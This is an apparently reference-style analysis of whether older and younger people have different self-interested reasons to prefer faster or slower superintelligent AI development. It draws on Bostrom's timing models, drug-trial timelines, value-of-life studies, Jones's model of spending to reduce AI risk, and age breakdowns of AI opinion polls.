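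A temporary pause might also never end. Bostrom notes in a footnote that if the people in charge are always of an age to gain from waiting, each new group could postpone the launch again. Under the rule, these postponements would eventually end if safety improved steadily. After 22 years, a new generation of 20-year-olds would want to wait about seven more, and the generation after that fewer still. After about 32 years, the risk would be below 0.7 per cent, and not even a 20-year-old would gain by waiting. Endless postponement becomes a real danger if safety work stalls while a noticeable risk remains, because people could keep hoping for progress that never comes.

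### Slowing ageing without advanced AI

People should want to wait longer if they are less likely to die while waiting. Suppose a new treatment cut the 80-year-old's yearly chance of death to 1 per cent, roughly that of someone in their early sixties, and kept it there. Her preferred delay would rise from none to about eight years. Bostrom gives an example with a larger effect, in which people become confident that ageing will slow by 90 per cent within five years. Most of them could then expect to survive a 50-year delay, with a total risk of death no higher than they would face today in less than ten years. The treatment would not have to exist yet, as long as people could count on it.

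Several readers on LessWrong objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely longer lives are without superintelligence. One pointed out that he models eight schedules of safety progress in detail but treats this possibility as a side case, even though he concedes that it could change the answer considerably. In this reader's view, the main results rest on an unstated assumption that the chance is close to zero, and they suit a sick person over 60 with no family better than they suit existing people as a whole.

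Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best delay, but that it has been slow and expensive treatments would take time to reach everyone. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late rather than early. He also mentioned, without giving probabilities, the danger of wars, engineered pandemics and a breakdown of order during a long wait. If people could become safe from both ageing and these dangers, he wrote, concern for existing people would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

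The objection is a good one, but uncertainty about ordinary medical progress weakens the case for speed much more for middle-aged people than for 80-year-olds. A treatment that arrives in 25 years could save people who are now 20 or 50 but will come too late for nearly everyone who is now 80.

Other readers proposed cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, death before the launch would not be final. Bostrom answered that current methods have a decent chance of already being good enough, but that hardly anyone uses them and the social obstacles look formidable. An 80-year-old would need to think she had a nearly even chance of being revived after a safe launch for a year's delay to be worth it to her, and few people are likely to be that confident.

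### What people want for each other

Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the old and the sick should prefer earlier launch dates than the young and healthy. So should people who are poor or unhappy, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Because age is only one of several factors, a seriously ill 30-year-old may have more reason to want an early launch than a healthy 70-year-old.

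He does not predict that surveys will show this pattern. People may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards. They may care about future generations, hope for profit or glory from an early launch, or misjudge their own interests. Some may hide a selfish preference because it would look bad. Many also care about someone of a different age.

On this last point, Bostrom argues that the effects roughly cancel, because he sees no clear reason to expect concern for grandchildren to outweigh concern for parents and grandparents.

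Even if the two effects cancel out in the average, they still reduce the conflict, because each moves one side towards the other. They also don't move both sides equally. If the grandmother and her grandson each care about the other's chance of reaching a safe launch as much as their own, they want the same delay. In the example with a 20 per cent risk falling by a tenth each year, both should choose about nine months. That moves the grandmother by less than a year and the grandson by more than two decades, because her chances fall quickly while they wait and his improve only slowly.

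The number of relatives also matters. If she has three grandchildren and counts each as much as herself, her preferred delay rises to about four years. Whether love for relatives leads someone to prefer speed or caution therefore depends on the makeup of the family, and a general claim that its effects cancel out is hard to defend.

Concern for people not yet born only favours a longer delay. A reader of Bostrom's paper reran the original model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With the 20 per cent starting risk falling by a tenth each year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Even a small sacrifice allows a long delay because waiting a little past the date that maximises life expectancy reduces it only slightly.

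### Preferences and consent

Haggstrom objects to the whole approach. He doubts that most people value their future the way the model does, and expects that anyone asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000 would find the question absurd. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what they want and that the calculation serves them better than their own opinions, and he rejects such paternalism when it could get everyone killed.

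He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study existing people first and leaving future generations for later work. In his view, Bostrom can use the paper's stated limits to disown conclusions that powerful people may still act on. He names Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as someone the paper might encourage.

Bostrom has answered similar complaints on LessWrong. He wrote that he would not defend a view limited to existing people as the correct one, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, and that complicated ethical questions are easier to study one part at a time. This is a fair defence of the method, but readers may still remember the advice to hurry and forget the assumptions behind it.

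Haggstrom's own position fits the model better than his criticism suggests. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, a purely selfish person of his age, 58, should want to wait about six years. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the wait is about 12 years.

Haggstrom's objection about consent is harder to answer. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. When a commenter complained that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably have the final say, and that an analysis of the options can inform the decision, whoever makes it.

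The majority that Haggstrom asks for would be fairly young. Half the world's people are younger than about 31, and many of them are children. At American death rates, a 31-year-old in the same 20 per cent example would prefer a delay of about 17 years. If the majority voted purely out of self-interest, the grandmother would very probably die before the delay ended.

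## Medical evidence on whether today's old would benefit in time

The timing models assume that longer life begins on the day of a successful launch. In practice, someone has to find each treatment, test it on people and get it to patients, and an 80-year-old keeps ageing in the meantime. Whether faster AI development would help her depends on how long those steps take and how much life a treatment can add for someone already old.

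### From a molecule to a pharmacy

Researchers first test a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then in three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety in about 50 people. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 tries to confirm the result in several hundred. A regulator then reviews the evidence. The durations and the older success rates below come from Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, and the newer rates from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

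| Stage | Time until the next stage | Drugs that go on, 2000–2018 | Drugs that go on, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 months | 68% | no figure |
| Phase 1 | 17 months | 60% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 27 months | 36% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 26 months | 66% | 55% |
| Regulator's review | 16 months | 88% | 92% |

The stages take almost ten years in total, about seven of them after the first human volunteer takes the drug. At the newer success rates, 6.7 per cent of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market.

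Testing in people has recently slowed. By a broader measure that includes the gaps between trials, clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Recruiting patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9.

AI has shortened the early stage of drug development, in which researchers choose a target in the body and find a molecule that acts on it. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* estimates that this stage usually takes three to five years. In some cases, AI has cut it to 18 months or less.

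AI may also have made Phase 1 failures rarer. In *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) reports, from a small sample, that 75 per cent of small companies' programmes that used AI passed Phase 1 in the latest three-year window, well above the rate for comparable programmes without it. The AI programmes did no better in Phase 2, and too few have finished Phase 3 to judge. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that found the same pattern. Some researchers doubt even the Phase 1 advantage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the argument that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

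If the advantage is real, more drugs will reach patients, but no single drug will reach them sooner. Raising Phase 1 success from 47 to 75 per cent, with the other rates unchanged, would raise a new drug's chance of approval from 6.7 to about 10.6 per cent. Even if AI discovered a drug today and human trials began tomorrow, it would still need the usual seven years of trials and review, and an 80-year-old has a little over a 60 per cent chance of living that long.

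### Rentosertib

The history of rentosertib, an AI-designed drug, shows which stages of drug development take the longest. The drug is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until breathing fails. Most patients are over 60, and half die within about two to four years of diagnosis.

In 2019, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine began looking for a drug target for lung fibrosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program called PandaOmics combined data from patients' lung tissue with the published literature to rank proteins that a drug might block. The top-ranked protein was TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a target for the disease. A second program, Chemistry42, proposed molecules to fit a pocket in the enzyme. Chemists made the most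 promising ones and improved them after early versions dissolved poorly and broke down too fast in liver tests. The whole search took about 18 months. A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers then raised no serious safety concerns.

The next trial gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in the 17 on placebo. A change of about 80 millilitres is enough for patients to notice. But the result justified little more than a larger trial, because with groups this small, the true change on the drug could plausibly have been anywhere from 11 to 186 millilitres. Seven patients on the highest dose had serious medical problems during the trial, compared with three on placebo.

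That trial gave its first patient the drug in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, and its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's timetable: the last of 320 patients joins in November 2028, results come in December 2029 and approval follows in September 2030. Finding the patients would take more than twice as long as the year each one spends on the drug. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, said that AI helps until there is a drug to test, and after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

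If the timetable holds, rentosertib will have taken nearly eleven years to go from target to approval, including one and a half years of AI-assisted discovery. Older people's chances of surviving the rest of the wait, estimated from the 2024 life table, are as follows.

| Age now | Alive in three years | Alive in four years | Alive in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 91% | 87% | 62% |
| 85 | 76% | 67% | 24% |

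The drug may also fail. Based on past success rates, its chance of approval is between about 51 per cent (recent drugs of all kinds) and 68 per cent (older figures for respiratory drugs). A 75-year-old therefore has roughly even odds of living to see it approved within four years, and an 85-year-old about two in five. These odds are for average people of each age. For someone diagnosed with the disease in September 2026, four years is at or beyond the median survival, and joining the trial may be the only way to get the drug in time.

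Approval doesn't guarantee wide use either. The two existing drugs slow the disease only modestly, but their patents are running out, and an expert interviewed by Drug Discovery News expected cheaper generics to be hard to displace. Another new drug may also reach patients first. Bristol Myers Squibb already has Phase 3 results for one, according to pharmaphorum's *BMS eyes filings for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis drug*.

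### What one cure adds at 80

If a new drug saves a woman from a heart attack at 84, she is still at risk from cancer, stroke, dementia and pneumonia, and each risk grows as she ages. Demographers call these competing causes of death, and because of them, curing any one disease adds surprisingly little to life expectancy. Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel calculated in *Science* in 1990 that eliminating every form of cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy at birth, and that eliminating ischaemic heart disease, in which blocked arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, would add about the same.

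People who are already old gain less. Suppose a cure prevented one in five deaths at every age from 80 onwards, roughly the effect of ending all heart disease. Death rates at those ages double about every six years, so cutting them by a fifth would only give an 80-year-old the death rates of a 78-year-old. Her remaining life expectancy would rise from 9.4 years to about 10.7 (this reference's own calculation).

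No single drug is likely to have so large an effect. About 7 in 100,000 Americans develop idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis each year, so even a perfect cure would hardly change the average, though it would matter greatly to the people who have the disease.

Cures of this kind fit the claim that the old have more reason to hurry. A 20-year-old would eventually gain more years than the 80-year-old from the end of heart disease, but almost all of them would come after he turned 60. He would therefore lose very little if the cure came in 2056 instead of 2030, while the 80-year-old would lose her entire gain. But her gain is only about a year of life, which under the accept-or-refuse rule would justify a catastrophe risk of at most 12 per cent at her age.

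### Slowing ageing and reversing it

Treating ageing itself would avoid the problem of competing causes of death, because it would postpone them all. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that this already happens in animals, where restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin delay age-related diseases and lengthen life. He argues that treating diseases one by one in people mostly lengthens the period of illness.

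The difference between slowing ageing and reversing it matters a great deal to the old. Suppose a treatment halved the speed of ageing from today. Someone who is 80 would then take twenty years to go through the death rates that people now go through between 80 and 90, but the treatment would not lower the already high rate she starts from. The next table gives the results by age, again using the 2024 life table. Its last two columns show the highest catastrophe risk a person should accept to have the treatment now, if the alternative is to get it in ten years with no risk.

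| Age | Years left now | Years left with ageing at half speed | Risk worth running for slower ageing now | Risk worth running for rejuvenation now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.7 | about 103 | 9% | under 1% |
| 50 | 32.0 | about 51 | 14% | 5% |
| 80 | 9.4 | about 12 | 21% | 56% |

Slower ageing would give a 20-year-old more than forty extra years and an 80-year-old three. If developers could launch AI only now or never, the young should accept more risk for it than the old, about 42 per cent at age 20 and 24 per cent at 80. For every medical gain considered before this one, the old should accept more risk than the young.

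If a treatment only slows ageing, delay also harms the young permanently, because the treatment can't undo the ageing that came before it. The old still have somewhat more reason to hurry, but the gap of decades in the timing models appears only if the treatment reverses ageing.

There is little evidence that any treatment can lengthen the lives of people who are already old. The essay *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* lists the main lines of research, including epigenetic reprogramming, which resets the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. Reprogramming has lengthened the remaining lives of animals that were already old, so it is more relevant to an 80-year-old than treatments that have to start early. No treatment has yet done the same in humans.

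Proving that a treatment works would also take time. To detect a one-fifth fall in the death rate by the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 630 deaths. If the subjects are 75 years old, that means following about 5,400 people for four years. Researchers could get an answer sooner by measuring changes in the blood that track ageing, but only if regulators came to accept those as a substitute for counting deaths.

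### Two forecasts

The best-known optimistic forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He thought this could include doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years, and he repeated the idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025.

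Amodei bases the forecast partly on the history of biology. He argues that a small number of discoveries, many made by the same few people, have driven most of the progress, so a vast supply of expert intelligence could multiply the number of such discoveries. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so testers need many patients to tell a weak effect from chance.

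The statistics support Amodei on that last point, because a trial needs only a quarter as many patients if the drug's effect is twice as large. With 80 patients instead of 320, and the same rate of recruitment, rentosertib's trial would finish about a year and a half earlier. Approval would still require the year of treatment, the regulator's review, and enough patients to catch rare side effects. Amodei's forecast therefore requires drugs much better than today's, and there is no sign of them yet in Phase 2 results. He also has a commercial interest in optimism about AI, since his company sells it.

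Even on his timetable, many of today's old would die too soon to benefit. The five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives. If it arrived today, an 85-year-old would have about a 59 per cent chance of living five more years and a 24 per cent chance of living ten.

Olshansky and colleagues argued the opposite in a 2024 *Nature Aging* paper, calling radical life extension in this century implausible. They studied death records from 1990 to 2019 in the countries where people live longest. Average life expectancy rose but maximum lifespan did not, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). Gains in life expectancy were slowing, and deaths were becoming concentrated in a narrower range of ages. They concluded that at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can slow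 ageing, according to the German journal sportärztezeitung.

That last condition removes much of the apparent disagreement. The death records reflect what vaccines, surgery and drugs for single diseases have achieved, and they are strong evidence that more of the same will add little. But nobody in the data had a treatment for ageing, so the records can't show what one would do. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough*, an advocate's reply to the paper, makes this point, while admitting that no such treatment has reached wide use.

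Past optimism about life extension is a reason for caution about dates. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) argued that extreme life extension deserved immediate attention because a modest first success could quickly lead to much larger ones. Someone who was 60 when that article appeared is now 82, and the first success has not yet come. AI is a new reason to expect faster progress, but an 80-year-old needs that progress within about a decade, not just sometime this century.

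### Which AI the cures need

The grandmother's interest in medicine gives her a reason to want faster frontier AI only if the medicine depends on it. Rentosertib did not depend on frontier AI. Its designers used programs built for biology and chemistry, and had chosen the molecule by about the middle of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. A pause on the most powerful general systems could leave such tools in use and let drug companies keep improving them.

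Amodei describes AI that would do nearly everything a biologist does, from choosing the question to directing the experiments, rather than a better tool for analysing data. The trial results give this view some support. Drugs usually fail in Phase 2 because blocking the chosen target doesn't help patients. Specialised tools have not yet improved on that, but a system that understood disease much better than people do might. Treatments that reverse ageing seem more likely than another lung disease drug to need such a system, though nobody has shown that they need it or that it would be enough.

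Specialised tools can therefore provide the modest gains already supported by evidence, and older people could have those gains without accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. An 80-year-old's selfish case for faster frontier AI depends on rejuvenation, which is the least certain benefit and has the most steps left.

Some of the wait for new drugs has nothing to do with AI. According to *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*, testing a drug in separate Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials typically takes 6.7 years, while a shared trial for the nerve disease ALS, which combines the two phases and tests several drugs side by side, takes 37 months per drug. The shared trial saves more than three and a half years, at least as much as AI saved in the search for rentosertib, and this would help an 80-year-old whether or not anyone slowed AI down.

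## Studies of what people of different ages pay for safety

Life tables and models can show what old and young people have reason to want. Economists have also tried to measure what people of different ages will actually give up to be safer.

### The price of a small risk

*The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) gives an example in which workers require an extra $500 a year to take a job with a 1-in-10,000 higher yearly chance of a fatal accident. Ten thousand of them would together collect an extra $5 million a year, and on average one more of them would die each year. That $5 million is the value of a statistical life, meaning what a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. It reflects the price each worker puts on a small risk, not what any of them would accept in exchange for certain death.

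Economists measure this value in two main ways. Wage studies compare the pay of similar workers in safer and more dangerous jobs. This method works only if workers know the risks and have some choice of job. Surveys ask people what they would pay to lower their own chance of dying. They can include retired people, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state.

### Fewer years, but not always cheaper ones

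Murphy and Topel calculated how the value of a person's remaining life changes with age from wages, spending and death rates, rather than measuring the differences directly. They set the average value between ages 25 and 55 at $6.3 million, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's figure at the time. The calculated value was about $7 million near age 30, $5 million at 50 and $2 million by 70.

The value of a single year of life rose to more than $350,000 around age 50, then fell by more than half by 80 as health and spending declined. The total value of a person's remaining years can fall even while each year becomes more valuable, because fewer years are left. Without discounting, forty years at $200,000 each are worth $8 million, while twenty years at $300,000 each are worth $6 million.

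In the same model, medical progress against a disease is worth most to people approaching the age when it usually strikes. Among men, the fall in death rates between 1970 and 2000 was worth most to 50-year-olds, at $460,000 each. If AI brought similar advances, the middle-aged would pay more for them than the very old.

In *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects*, Aldy and Viscusi (2008) matched full-time workers' actual wages from 1993 to 2000 with the rate of fatal accidents in each worker's industry and age group. They adjusted for education, occupation, region and the risk of injury. Most earlier studies had applied one death rate to everyone in an industry, although older workers die in accidents more often in nearly every industry. The results for 2000 cover 123,439 workers.

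| Age | Value of a statistical life, 2000 |
|---|---|
| 18–24 | $3.7 million |
| 25–34 | $9.4 million |
| 35–44 | $9.7 million |
| 45–54 | $8.1 million |
| 55–62 | $3.4 million |

The youngest workers had the most years to lose, yet they accepted danger for about as little extra pay as the oldest. A likely reason is that they were short of money and could not borrow against their future earnings. The value of a statistical life depends on what people can afford as well as how much they want to live, so it is a poor measure of what a 20-year-old stands to lose.

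Part of the fall at older ages is a cohort effect. The generation that was 60 in 2000 had lower lifetime incomes than the generation that was 40. When Aldy and Viscusi adjusted for year of birth, the value peaked at $7.8 million at age 46 and was $5.1 million at 62, compared with $1.7 million without the adjustment. With this adjustment, each remaining year of life was worth about $350,000 to a 62-year-old, more than to any worker under 40.

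Wage studies reveal little about people past retirement, so Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha (2024) used medical spending instead in *The Value of Statistical Life for Seniors*. They linked survey answers from 22,206 Americans aged 67 and over to official records of their treatment and deaths. Sick people spend more on care and also die sooner, so a plain comparison would make the care look useless. The researchers therefore used differences in spending due to the local supply of care, and estimated those differences from people who had moved between areas.

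These patients' spending on a better chance of survival implies a value of just under $1 million at age 67, falling almost steadily after that. Each remaining year was worth about $70,000 to people in their late sixties and $20,000 to those in their early nineties. The estimates are imprecise, and the upper limit for people in their late sixties is about $5 million. Much of the gap between $5.1 million at 62 and $1 million at 67 probably comes from the change of method, since it is too abrupt to be the effect of five years of ageing.

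### The senior death discount

Surveys of older people caused a political fight in 2003. The George W. Bush administration had proposed new limits on power plant pollution, known as the Clear Skies initiative, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had published two estimates of the benefits. The main estimate was $93 billion. The alternative, which included a discount for age, was $11 billion. The alternative estimate used a value of $2.3 million for the life of someone over 70 and $3.7 million for a younger person's, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors*.

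The 37 per cent discount on older lives could remove at most 37 per cent of the benefits, so it cannot explain most of the gap between the two estimates. The alternative estimate also lowered the value of younger lives, from $6.1 million to $3.7 million. But opponents focused on the lower value given to older lives, which they called the "senior death discount". The Los Angeles Times article *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* reported that protesters at a hearing in Los Angeles wore stickers offering 37 per cent off.

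John Graham, the White House official who oversaw new regulations, replied that recent analyses had also valued each remaining year of life at $273,000 for older people and $172,000 for younger people. Officials were valuing older people's lives less in total but more per year, so each side could cite a figure that supported its position.

The discount came from a 1982 British survey by Michael Jones-Lee. Surveys in Britain and Canada suggested that older people would pay about 35 per cent less than other adults for the same reduction in risk. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, surveyed older Americans and could not reproduce the British result. The evidence for a sharp drop at 70 was therefore weak. Whether older lives should count for less is a separate moral question.

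The EPA dropped the discount in May 2003. Graham then advised all agencies to use the same value at every age. According to the Federalist Society, he also recommended that they report results both per life and per year of life, because a simple value per year could understate the benefits of rules that mainly protect older people.

American agencies still generally use a single figure, now about $10 million. But in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths that its rules prevent by reducing fine particles and ozone, because it said the estimates were too uncertain. In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) object that the agency had published ranges of uncertainty for decades, and that it still counts the costs to industry, which are also uncertain. ABC News (2026) reported that Lee Zeldin, the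 head of the EPA, said the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits. Air pollution mostly kills older people, whose lives were given 37 per cent less weight in the alternative estimate of 2003. The agency's totals now include no money value for preventing these deaths at any age.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones had earlier asked what risks AI's benefits would justify. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that AI is coming and asks what society should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person.

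In the baseline case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 per cent. People in the model weigh the consumption they give up against the years of life they might lose, and they place no value on future generations.

Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. Because most of the inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP across the simulations. In about 65 per cent of them it was at least 1 per cent, which is more than $310 billion a year according to Gilson (2026). In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

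The baseline result does not follow from its own assumptions, however. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. It would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to count ten years of spending when it works out the gain in safety, but only one year of spending when it works out the cost. Once all ten years of cost are included, even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is nothing. (This correction and the figures by age below are this reference's own calculations.)

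Jones's broader conclusion still holds if the danger is greater. In a survey he cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At 5 per cent, the recommended spending under the corrected model is about 8 per cent of GDP a year.

Jones starts with a value of $10 million for the life of an average American, who is about 40 and has 40 years left. Jones reduces this to $7.5 million because ten of those years will have passed when the catastrophe comes. That amounts to $250,000 for each remaining year. The same value per year gives the following results for a society that valued every life like that of a 25-year-old or a 75-year-old.

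| Age today | Years left at the time of the catastrophe | Jones's model, 1% risk | Corrected, 1% risk | Corrected, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 45 | 20% of GDP a year | None | 13% |
| 40 | 30 | 16% | None | 8% |
| 75 | about 4, allowing for earlier death | None | None | None |

The 75-year-old's figure is zero largely because the danger is ten years away. By then, that person has a 38 per cent chance of having died and, if still alive, would have few years left. If the danger were immediate, the 75-year-old would have about 12 years to lose, and removing a 1 per cent risk would be worth about $30,000 to them, compared with nearly $140,000 to the 25-year-old.

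Using the same value for each year of life also overstates how much young people are willing to pay for safety. In Aldy and Viscusi's results for 2000, the value for workers aged 18 to 24 was less than half that for workers aged 35 to 44. If support for costly safety work matched what people actually pay, it would be strongest among people in their thirties and forties.

Growiec and Prettner reach a more drastic conclusion. In their model, avoiding even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe would justify giving up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, for ever. But they assume a far higher value of life than Jones does, as they did when calculating the acceptable risk.

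People who would pay little for safety research also do not necessarily want AI sooner. An 80-year-old who would be worse off after a ten-year delay could still benefit from research that made the launch safer without postponing it. She would have less reason than her grandson to pay for it, but no selfish reason to oppose it if someone else paid.

### Trading time for health

*Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998) gives some idea of how much time old people would give up for better health. The researchers interviewed 414 patients at four American medical centres. They asked each patient to choose between a year in their current health and a shorter time in excellent health, and looked for the shorter time that the patient valued as much as the year.

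On average, the patients valued a year in their current health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of that year for excellent health, although fewer than a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 41 per cent would not give up any time. But 6 per cent preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current state.

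These answers translate roughly into an acceptable risk of death. Someone who would give up one month in twelve for excellent health should accept up to about an 8 per cent chance of immediate death to get it, if their lifespan would otherwise stay the same. For the average patient, the limit is 19 per cent. Most of these patients would therefore not take a large risk for restored health alone, even though they were over 80 and in hospital.

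The researchers excluded hospice patients and people who could not be interviewed, so the sickest people are missing. Older Americans outside hospital also gave different answers. *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) found that people in a national sample valued ten years in imperfect health the same as 6.86 years in perfect health, which implies an acceptable risk of about 31 per cent.

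Tsevat and colleagues also questioned the people who would make decisions for the patients, mostly spouses and adult children, and found them unreliable judges of what the patients wanted. A fifth of them overestimated by three months or more how much of a year the patient would give up. A young person who assumes that a grandparent has little left to lose may be making the same mistake. Patients who survived another year were slightly less willing to give up time than before.

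### From one person's risk to everyone's

The price that someone puts on a small risk cannot simply be multiplied to get the price of a large one. The workers in the wage studies faced yearly risks of around 1 in 10,000, while the AI risks under discussion run from 1 per cent to 20 per cent or more. At $5 million a life, avoiding a 20 per cent risk would be worth $1 million, which is more than most people could ever pay.

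Very small risks raise the opposite problem. The American judge Richard Posner, considering the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet, valued each life at only $50,000 because the risk was so small. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article on the same danger, rejects this reasoning and uses $5 million, on the principle that a life is worth the same however likely its loss. For a population of six billion, the loss comes to $300 trillion at Posner's value and $30,000 trillion at the article's. Measurements of everyday risks cannot settle which value is right.

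The trade is also different, because workers give up safety for money, while the grandmother would be risking her remaining years on fast AI for the chance of more years. If she values each year at $20,000 instead of $350,000, the possible loss and the possible gain shrink in the same proportion, so the risk she would accept stays the same. The low values that economists find in old age are therefore not evidence that old people would be more willing to take risks with AI.

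Finally, the wage studies and the study of medical spending both measure what people give up to protect themselves. A roofer who asks for extra pay is thinking about his own risk of falling, and his family would survive his death. An AI catastrophe that killed a grandmother would also kill her children and grandchildren. She might pay little to lower her own risk of dying next year but nearly everything she owns to lower theirs, and researchers couldn't learn this from her medical bills or past wages.

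## Polls on AI's risks, speed and regulation by age

Pollsters can ask people directly about AI's dangers, and several polls also cover how fast it should advance. If older people wanted AI to advance quickly and younger people wanted to delay it, older respondents should be more likely than younger ones to call its progress too slow, or at least about right.

### Too fast at every age

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. In every age group, between 61 and 65 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, 2026). Among all adults, 19 per cent thought the pace about right and 2 per cent thought it too slow (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The view that AI was advancing too slowly must therefore have been uncommon in every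 age group.

Views on the pace of AI differ far more by party than by age. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by a news agency and the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing "too quickly", including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. The 22-point gap between the parties compares with a four-point gap between the highest and lowest age groups in the February survey.

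Other polls do find an age difference in views on speed, but it is the opposite of the one claimed. In May 2026, 71 per cent of the Americans polled by YouGov (2026) said AI development was moving too fast. The figure was 79 per cent among people aged 65 and over, the highest of any age group, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. In another YouGov (2026) poll three weeks later, 28 per cent of adults under 45 were content with the pace, compared with 18 per cent of those aged 45 and over.

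The two pollsters' results may differ on age because they treated uncertainty differently. The answers to the May question add up to 100 per cent with nobody unsure, while 16 per cent of Pew Research Center's respondents chose "not sure". Older people choose that answer more often on other questions about AI. If they also did so on Pew's question, older people with an opinion were more likely than younger ones to say "too quickly", as in the May poll.

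The "65 and over" category is also too broad to test the claim well. In the timing models' main example, the preferred delay reaches zero only in the early to mid seventies, so many people in that group should still want to wait. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, reports separate figures for people born between 1928 and 1945, who were 80 or older. One in five of them was excited about AI, compared with 35 per cent of the youngest adults, and half of the oldest group were not excited at all. Few respondents can have been that old, so the figures are rough, but they show no sign of impatience among the people who, according to the models, should be most impatient.

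The polls count against the idea that older people already support rapid AI development, but they don't prove that old and young have the same interests. Someone who would like AI to arrive a year later and someone who would like it to arrive twenty years later can both answer that it is moving "too quickly". In the timing models, if a launch today had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, an 80-year-old should want to wait three years and a 20-year-old 27 years, yet both could truthfully give that answer.

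### How the young caught up

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has also asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of each age group that was more concerned.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
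| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
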